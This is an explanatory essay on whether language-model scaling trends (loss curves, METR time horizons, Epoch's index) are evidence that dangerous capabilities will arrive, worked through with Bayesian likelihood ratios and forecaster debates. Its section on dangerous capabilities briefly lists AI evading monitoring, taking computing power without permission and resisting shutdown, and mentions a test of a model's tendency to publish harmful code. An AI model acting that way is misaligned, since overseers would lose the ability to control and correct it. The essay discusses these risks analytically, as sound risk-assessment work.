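# Are the Scaling Gains of Large Language Models Evidence That Dangerous Capabilities Will Follow?

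## What scaling gains are and what counts as a dangerous capability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as software agents that write code and carry out tasks on a computer. They have improved steadily for years as developers have used more computation, more data and larger models and, since 2024, given models more time to work on each answer. Scaling gains are the improvements that come with increases in these inputs.

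Some forecasters treat the record of scaling gains as strong evidence that models will acquire dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks or to help someone build a biological weapon. Others accept the record but consider it much weaker evidence. The disagreement matters for policy because some proposals to limit AI development are based on the trend.

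### How developers train a model

Building a model starts with pretraining. The developer gathers a large body of text and code and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Throughout the body of text, the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable.

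Any facts or rules of reasoning in the network are there because they help with prediction, not because someone wrote them in. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the usual explanation that internet text records the products of human thought, including political arguments and mathematical reasoning, so a program that predicts the text better also models those products better.

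Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a model that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Some papers report the same quantity as log-perplexity.

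Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a series of loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. The loss on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce major new mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from roughly 37% to 47%. That rise seems small compared with the change in what the models could do, and Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

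A pretrained model predicts text well but makes an awkward assistant, so developers train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. For reinforcement learning, they have the model make many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more probable. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which is why the industry calls them reasoning models.

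### Scaling laws and the newer kinds of scaling

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training computation. Kearns traces the idea to papers by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. The early work showed that loss falls smoothly as developers increase all three quantities in the right proportions, and Hoffmann and colleagues revised the proportions, concluding that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. For computation the curve has the form of a power law:

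L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training computation and L is the loss. L₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller training runs. The exponent b is small in practice.

Suppose that b is 0.05, the floor is zero and a model starts with a loss of 1.00. Ten times more computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Another tenfold increase takes the loss to about 0.79, and halving the original loss would take around a million times the original computation. Each equal reduction in loss therefore takes more computation than the one before. Kearns, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that developers nonetheless increased the training computation of leading language models tenfold every 1.2 years after 2017, when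 researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design that nearly all of these models use.

The scaling law predicts loss, not skills such as writing a working program or finding a flaw in one, so the link from loss to any such skill has to be established separately. Pachocki points out that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, and expects that near this floor, small reductions in loss will go with larger jumps in ability.

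Two newer kinds of scaling are reinforcement learning, where a developer uses more computation to train the model by trial and reward, and running time, where the finished model uses more computation on each answer. Pretraining loss doesn't properly capture the gains from either. Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning leaves the loss unchanged even though it raises capability drastically. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The effects of the two newer kinds are hard to separate in the record because, as Epoch AI notes, developers scaled up both within the same few months of 2024.

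### Two summary measures of progress

Because loss misses so much, most public argument about the trend relies on measures of what finished models can do. One is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on a computer, attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which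 that chance is 50%.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

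*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the estimates for successive models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper bound, even though METR (2026) had just enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR now marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

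The larger omissions are in the kind of work measured. The tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and shifting goals. Time horizons also vary greatly by field. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026) on the measure's limits, reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight, and one of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on making coffee in the real world. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for tasks where failure has serious consequences. Measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, far more than METR has.

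Epoch AI takes a different approach. Its Epoch Capabilities Index merges scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single number for each model. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers, and Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied them to AI. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

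1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so a sudden jump in a benchmark score may reflect a steep slope more than an improvement in the model.

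The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By Epoch AI's fit, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Epoch calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, without information about computation or training, so the index can track improvement but cannot by itself attribute it to scale. It also has the weaknesses of benchmarks, including the chance that developers tune their models to them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

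Neither METR's time horizon nor Epoch's general index was designed to measure dangerous capabilities. METR's suite contains some cybersecurity tasks, but a model can lengthen its time horizon by getting better at ordinary programming. Epoch has a separate cyber index that includes hacking benchmarks omitted from the general one.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. A model has such an ability if it can do the task when someone makes a serious effort to get it to. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a passed one, since better prompts or tools might have brought the ability out.

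Having an ability is different from tending to use it. A model that can write malicious software might do so only when asked, or might do so unasked while pursuing some other task. Evaluators test for tendencies separately. The safety report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, includes a test of the model's tendency to publish harmful content in the public libraries from which programmers download shared code.

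Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm also depends on who has access, what safeguards the developer has added, and how well the targets can defend themselves. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so the same capability comes with more opportunity for misuse. Inferring a likely catastrophe from a growing capability therefore requires further premises about tendencies, access and defence, none of which are part of the argument from scaling.

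Developers and evaluators usually worry about four abilities. Hacking here means finding and exploiting software flaws with little or no human help. It is the clearest case of dual use, because the same skill helps defenders find flaws and repair them. With biological and chemical weapons, the concern is how much a model adds to what a person could already do, either by letting a novice reach the level of a trained scientist or by letting a trained scientist make a more harmful weapon. Automated AI research does no direct damage, but it could speed up progress on everything else, leaving less time to respond. Escape from human control covers abilities such as evading monitoring, obtaining computing power without permission and resisting shutdown. Capability and tendency are especially easy to confuse here, since a model that can evade monitoring poses this risk only if it tends to do so or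 if someone directs it to.

There is no agreed point at which any of these abilities becomes dangerous. Companies set thresholds in their safety policies, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic decides close cases by judgement and does not state what result would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the next biology threshold but disputed Anthropic's decision that it had not crossed the automated research threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thought the company had crossed that threshold. So a forecast that dangerous capabilities will come can be hard to score even afterwards, unless the forecaster names the ability and the level in advance.

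### The argument from scaling

The case for expecting danger from the trend has four premises:

1. Models have improved steadily with scale.
2. The improvement will continue.
3. General improvement brings dangerous capabilities with it.
4. So the record of improvement is evidence that dangerous capabilities will come.

Premise 1 is about the past, although "with scale" needs some care because developers also improved their methods during the same years. Premise 2 is an extrapolation. Premise 3 moves from general measures to particular abilities, and it needs its own support because we cannot tell from a falling loss or a rising index score which skill will come next. Premise 4 is about evidence, and a person can reject it while believing that dangerous capabilities are coming or already here. For example, someone who has seen a model break into a hardened network may think the general trend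 adds nothing to what that test showed.

Pachocki openly relies on the trend. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be, and he proposes that developers agree on limits tied partly to loss. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that January's forecasts of software skills already looked much too conservative.

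The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's headline figures are for 50% success on software tasks, and that much of the recent gain probably came from added tools such as code interpreters, not from scale. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether the feared scenarios will occur. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolated charts imply.

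## When an observation is evidence, and how strong

Marcus, Witkin and Naam do not deny that the scores have gone up, but they dispute the inference from those gains to dangerous capabilities. Whether that inference works depends on what makes one thing evidence for another.

In probability theory, an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the hypothesis.

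A new model's improvement over the last one is evidence that dangerous capabilities are coming only to the extent that it was likelier if they are coming than if they are not. The improvement fits well with the idea that they are coming, but it may fit nearly as well with a future in which models keep getting better at exams and ordinary programming and never become dangerous. The release can feel like confirmation to someone who looks only at the top half of that fraction.

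### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should move a probability, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one. The probability someone starts with is the prior.

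Hypothesis A is that present methods will reach dangerous capability, and hypothesis B is that scores will keep rising but present methods will not reach it. Suppose for now that one of the two must be true, and that a forecaster gives A a prior of 20%. A developer then releases a model that lands on the trend line. The forecaster thinks this result had a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.75 if B is true, because scores also rise under B. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, so the odds of A go from 0.25 to 0.30 and its probability goes from 20% to about 23%.

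Now suppose the forecaster learns the result of a test for which A and B give different predictions, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help. Under A, the chance of a pass is 0.6, since the model may not have the ability yet. Under B, it is 0.05, since the test may be flawed. A single pass has a ratio of 12 and raises the probability of A from 20% to 75%.

| Observation | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio | A moves from 20% to |
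|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lands on the trend | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Model falls short of the trend | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Model passes the hacking test | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |
| Model fails the hacking test | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 10% |

These numbers are invented, and the results depend on them. If the chance of an on-trend release under B had been 50%, the ratio would have been 1.8 and the probability of A would have risen to 31%. So two people who disagree about how strong the trend is as evidence may do so because they disagree about how likely steady improvement would be under B, where nothing dangerous comes of it.

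How much an observation raises a hypothesis also depends on which rivals are considered. Suppose there is a third hypothesis, C, that scores will soon stall, and that the forecaster starts with 20% on A, 50% on B and 30% on C. If C gives an on-trend model a probability of only 0.2, one such release lowers C to about 10% and raises A to about 29%. Most of A's gain comes from C becoming less likely, and the odds of A against B still rise only by the factor of 1.2. This may explain why the early scaling results impressed people more than the later ones should. In 2020 many observers took a stall seriously, and a model that stayed on the curve was good evidence against it. After several more years of gains, C has less probability left to lose.

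### Ten models on trend

A ratio of 1.2 is small, but the ratios of independent observations multiply. If ten independent releases in a row land on the trend, the combined ratio is 1.2 to the tenth power, about 6.2, and the probability of A rises from 20% to about 61%. Releases are independent here if, once we know which hypothesis is true, the result of one doesn't change what we expect from the next.

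Successive models probably don't meet that demanding condition, because they share methods, data sources, chips and often a developer. In the extreme case, all ten releases depend on one thing, such as whether more computation keeps producing gains during those years, so either all ten land on the trend or all ten miss it. Once the first has landed on it, the other nine are certain to do so under both hypotheses, so each has a ratio of 1 and A stays at 23%.

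The truth is likely somewhere between. If each release after the first had a 0.98 probability of success under A and 0.95 under B, given the earlier successes, ten of them would raise the probability of A to about 28%. The general rule is to multiply the likelihood ratios, calculating each one given the observations already made. The rule also applies to different measures. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index cover many of the same models, so a rise in both is much weaker evidence than two independent rises would be.

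When observations depend on each other, later ones can carry more weight than earlier ones. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) compare two accounts of a process like a coin toss. On the first, the chance of success is one half. On the second, it could be anything between zero and one, with every value equally likely. An analyst who starts at 50% on each and sees five successes in a row should end at 84% for the second account. The first success has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the second account over the first, because both gave it an even chance. The second success has a ratio of 4/3, and a sixth would have 12/7. Each success makes a high chance of success more plausible under the second account, so that account gives the next success a higher probability, while the first account keeps it at one half. The weight of one more success therefore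 depends on the earlier results and on which accounts are being compared.

People make the same mistake when they multiply probabilities down a chain of premises. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk of catastrophe from AI by considering five protections: a 10% chance that humanity never builds the dangerous systems, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe, a 70% chance that better methods succeed if it does not, a 60% chance that people catch the problem in time, and a 20% chance that the systems could not defeat humanity. Multiplying the chances that all five fail gives 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that people who reason this way rarely update enough after each stage. If the first two protections have failed, the problem is probably hard, so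 the third is likelier to fail too. The blogger had said that the figures already allowed for this. Harms doubts it, and shows that the method can just as easily produce alarming estimates. For example, mechanically multiplying a 99% chance of surviving each year over a hundred years gives a 63% chance of disaster.

### Why expected news moves a forecaster so little

Most forecasters expect the next model to be better than the last. In the example, the forecaster's probability that the next release will be on the trend is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 78%. If it is, the probability of A rises to 23%. If it falls short, which has a probability of 22%, the probability of A drops to 9%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 20%, the forecaster's original probability for A.

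This always happens. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the name in the title to the rule that a forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to have after looking. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The formula is the law of total probability. Metodiev and colleagues prove a more general version that holds for any number of possible observations and any waiting time. *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, puts it as "today's prior is our expectation for tomorrow's posterior", where the posterior is the probability after the evidence.

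News a forecaster was certain of therefore cannot change the forecaster's probability. News that was merely likely can change it a little, and the unlikely opposite must be able to change it a lot. A release that falls short of the trend has a ratio of 0.4, which cancels about five releases that land on it. Counting every success as support and no failure as a setback breaks this rule. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described the courts' reasoning in 1631. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. They were wrong because a good life can be evidence of witchcraft only if a bad life is evidence against it.

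The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies the rule to a pattern he noticed in himself and others. A developer releases a better model, people try it, and many who had not been worried that AI might destroy humanity become much more worried. The increase in worry makes sense if the model surprised them, but not if they had expected a model that good.

Carlsmith explains the mistake with GPT-6, which at the time was a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall figure should be 42%. But asked in advance, while the model is still an abstraction, the same person may guess 20% for the scary case and so arrive at 18% overall. Then the model comes out, they try it, and they jump to 50%. In principle someone could make money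 from them. At 20% they would agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale going through only if GPT-6 turns out scary. By the time it does, they value the ticket at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the obvious difficulty of collecting.)

He thinks he made this error himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant systems by then at 65%. Together these implied that if he saw the systems built, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding a catastrophe. On reflection he expected to be far more frightened, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

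The rule also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. A forecaster should give at most a 1-in-x chance that their probability will one day be x times larger. Otherwise the average of the possible later probabilities would be higher than the present one, since none of them can be below zero. A forecaster with 20% on A should give at most a one-in-three chance to reaching 60%. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone who holds that figure should give at most one chance in ten thousand to ever reaching 0.2%. If they say that GPT-6 is right on the trend they expected, and then feel that the risk might be 1% after all, their earlier number was too low. The limit also applies to falling probabilities, so someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

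Carlsmith notes that a predictable change in one's estimate of a risk isn't always a mistake. Imagine a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so after one mile. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill. The risk of death is now 8%, and there is an 80% chance that no sign will appear and the risk will rise to 10%. Similarly, somebody who thinks powerful AI likely and catastrophe unlikely can expect to grow somewhat more worried as the technology arrives. But in the boat, the missing sign justifies raising the estimate only to 10%, not to 50%.

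There are two reasons not to apply this rule mechanically. It assumes that the later judgement is better than the earlier one, and Carlsmith gives a counterexample: someone afraid of flying should not raise their estimate of a crash now because they know they will panic on the plane. He also warns against protecting an old number for the sake of consistency. If the earlier estimate was wrong, the right response is to say "oops" and change it, however unlikely the old estimate made such a change.

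One reader of the essay considered people whose worry swings between, say, 20% and 30% from week to week. A consistent forecaster at 20% can give at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%, so the chance of ten full swings up and back should be less than half a percent. Another reader questioned how foreseeable the recent models had been. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so some people who took the trend seriously concluded that it had to end soon. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months. If that is right, an informed person had some reason to be surprised by the models of 2022 and 2023, and some of the alarm was legitimate.

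The rule covers only forecasters' expectations about their own estimates, not about other people's. *Information Validates the Prior* (*American Economic Review: Insights*) proves that, under certain conditions, each person expects better information to bring someone else's estimate closer to their own. Suppose Anne gives A 80%, Bob gives it 20%, and both await the hacking test in the table. Bob expects his estimate to stay at 20% on average. Anne thinks a pass has a 49% chance, so she expects Bob's estimate to rise to about 42% on average. A worried person may therefore be consistent in expecting sceptics to grow more worried at each release, as may a sceptic who expects worried people to grow less so.

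### Granting the evidence and denying the weight

A person can accept an observation as evidence without changing their mind much, as a late 2021 exchange about GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, shows. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, how far GPT-3's abilities counted against his views and in favour of those of Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual progress. They discussed two ways to interpret the model.

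Yudkowsky called it "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", meaning the view of Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, which Yudkowsky thought close to Christiano's. He said this was because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. That is a good reason in terms of likelihood ratios, because a recorded forecast fixes what a view made probable before anybody can adjust it to fit the result. But it did not persuade Yudkowsky that developers could extend the same design to 300 trillion parameters, train it on ten trillion samples and get human-level performance.

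This is consistent. Yudkowsky gave no numbers, but someone who initially gives the hypothesis a 2% probability and accepts a likelihood ratio of 3 ends below 6%. They accept that the observation is real evidence and still think the hypothesis is very probably false.

Later in the conversation he said GPT-3 was some evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and some evidence that its task needed shallower thinking than he had expected. He compared it to the game of Go, which many people had thought would need much deeper thought than chess. When a machine does something that seemed to require real understanding, either the machine has more understanding than we thought or the task needed less. The more probable the second explanation is, the less the achievement shows about machines. If we find out exactly why a score rose, the rise itself may provide no further evidence,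 which philosophers call screening off.

The problem with the second explanation is that it can explain away any achievement. If each task is judged shallow as soon as a model can do it, no achievement will ever count as evidence, and we will be reasoning like Spee's courts. Ngo pressed this point by asking about a future model that could hold its own in debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky replied that a model could do that with arguments it had read elsewhere and still be unable to do science. Ngo said that this position was not unreasonable but made it "harder to produce tests that we have opposing predictions on".

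Yudkowsky and Ngo looked for such tests with little success. Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-4, or a GPT-5 that was merely GPT-3 with more layers and training, would write sound and correct science papers, though he could imagine such a surprise. Ngo didn't take the other side, since he thought there was something "quite magical" in the idea that a model trained on scientific papers would start to produce credible hypotheses about nanotechnology. He did predict that shallow methods would work for mathematics, as they had for Go, but Yudkowsky also thought mathematics shallower than science, and Ngo concluded that they were not finding strong disagreements there either. AI has since produced major new mathematical results, but these do little to settle this particular argument, because neither man's view made them especially unlikely in the long run. Correct science from a model that was just a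 larger GPT-3 would have counted against Yudkowsky's view, but developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning, so nobody has run that test cleanly.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky made another claim that at first seems to break his own rule. He said that on some questions, learning almost any specific fact would move a person in one predictable direction. His example was that anyone who learned how the first human-level AI used computation would stop thinking the human brain's computation was a good guide to it. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) reconciles the claim with the rule. If a person expects nearly every fact to push them the same way, their prior isn't yet the average of their expected later probabilities, and they should move it now. Ngo wasn't convinced that he was in that position. He said he had twice looked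 into the specifics of an argument for rapid progress and come away believing it less.

### Weak evidence, a weak case and a lack of proof

A likelihood ratio of 1.2 should move a forecaster from 20% to 23%, and a ratio of 1 should leave the forecaster at 20%. Witkin's claim that METR's benchmark gives almost no evidence about the feared scenarios means that the ratio is very close to 1. It doesn't imply that the scenarios are likely or unlikely. If Witkin is right, a forecaster who had gone up to 23% because of the benchmark should go back to about 20%, and has no reason to go lower.

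The total evidence for A can be strong even if one observation is weak. Ten independent weak observations raised the probability of A to 61%, and a single pass on the hacking test raised it more than all ten together. So someone who considers the trend weak evidence may still think the danger very probable on other grounds. Strong evidence can also leave A improbable. With a prior of 1%, a pass on the hacking test raises the probability of A only to about 11%. Whether anyone should base policy on evidence as weak as a ratio of 1.2 is a separate question from how much that evidence should change their beliefs.

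Another common objection is that nobody has proved that dangerous capabilities will follow. Harms rejected this kind of argument when he defended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, against the complaint that it had not established its thesis. He wrote that inconclusive evidence is "a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves". Before the telescope, nobody had good evidence that other planets had moons. That was a reason to be unsure, but it didn't make moons less likely, since people without telescopes would have lacked evidence even if the moons existed.

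Harms is right up to a point, but lack of proof does count against a hypothesis when proof by now was more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. In the table, a model that fails the hacking test lowers A from 20% to 10%, because a pass had a probability of 0.6 under A and almost zero under B. If the test instead comes many years early, when a pass has a probability of 0.05 under A and 0.01 under B, a failure lowers A only to about 19%. Similarly, the failure of a thesis's best advocates to write a convincing book is evidence against the thesis if they could probably have written one by now were it true. It shows little if good evidence on the subject would be scarce in any case.

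The same rules of evidence apply to both sides. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, and he replies that evidence doesn't work like that. He does think some dangers might give no warning until very late, and someone who believes this can reasonably take little comfort from years of harmless models. But if harmless models were to be expected whether or not the danger is real, then so, largely, were the small alarming incidents along the way, and the same person can't claim much support from those. Similarly, a model failing a test this year is only slight evidence against a forecast of dangerous capability "at some point", but it would be much stronger evidence against a forecast that named the ability and the year.

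## What drives the gains and how long they can continue

Premise 1 of the argument from scaling is that models have improved steadily with scale, and premise 2 is that the improvement will continue. The scores support the claim of steady improvement, but the role of scale is more doubtful, because developers changed their methods while they were adding computation. The causes matter for premise 2, because a forecaster who extends a trend line assumes that whatever produced the trend will keep producing it.

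### Extending a line without knowing its cause

Sceptics object that we can't predict anything from a trend we can't explain. A chart of scores against dates combines several causes, such as more chips, more researchers, better data and new training methods, and it may look smooth until one of them stops contributing. Many growing quantities follow an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and flattens near a limit. Early on, such a curve looks much like unlimited growth, so we can't tell where the limit is from a good fit to past points.

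Benchmark scores level off as they approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI lists results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. Another gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have gone past 100%. GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Scores can't go much above 93% without cheating because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

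The usual reply is that progress can continue even if each S-curve levels off. When models max out one test, researchers write a harder one, and when one method levels off, developers have so far found another. Suppose each new method adds ten points to a capability index in its first year and nothing after that. If a new method arrives every year, the index keeps rising by ten points a year.

This explains a steady trend, but extending the trend means predicting that new methods will keep arriving often enough to sustain it. That prediction seems reasonable for a year or two, since developers have already planned the chips and begun some of the research. It is much weaker for a decade, and the smoothness of the past curve does little to support it.

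### The trend up to November 2026

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about ten points a year. It then reached 155 in December 2025, 159 in March 2026, 162 in June and, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, 174 with Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or roughly 19 a year. The exact rate is uncertain because scores for the same model can differ by a few points between publications. For example, GPT-6 Astra had 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and 169 by November.

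METR's time horizon estimate rose from about two hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, doubling every two and a half months. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, so the doubling time could be anywhere from five weeks to five months. METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, so this series provides little information about later models.

Both measures had already sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April, and that growth in time horizons accelerated by 40% in October, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under those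 conditions, which may be why WeirdML scores kept to their earlier trend. If so, the 2024 acceleration came from a particular kind of training rather than a general speedup.

The sharpest change is in OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

### Why the faster fall in loss was a surprise

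Standard scaling laws gave reason to expect that loss would fall more slowly over time. Under a power law, if developers increase computation by the same factor every year, loss falls by slightly less each year.

Kearns estimates that the industry's computation grows tenfold every 1.2 years. At that pace, under the same illustrative law as before, with an exponent of 0.05, a floor of zero and a starting loss of 0.90, loss falls by about 0.08 in the first year and 0.075 in the second. A fall of 0.022 in a year would need computation to grow only 1.6-fold. A fall of 0.156 would need it to grow about 45-fold, and nobody expands data centres that fast. So either the method changed or the computation was already available but there had been no method that could use it.

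In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues for something like the latter. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and could apply the spare computation it had accumulated. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter considers this the leading explanation and thinks METR should have included it in its report.

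It does fit the longer record. From GPT-3.5 to the recent model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year, which is an ordinary rate under the illustrative law. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computation and to a lesser extent to automation, although it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

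Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small and that the company changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so changing the tokens can change the loss even if the model is no better at predicting the text. If the new tokens are harder to predict, the graph understates the progress made before 2025 and makes the later fall look more sudden. But if OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer throughout, the change can't explain the fall in 2026 itself. Microsoft, using OpenAI's data and tokenizer, reported a loss of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 model, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

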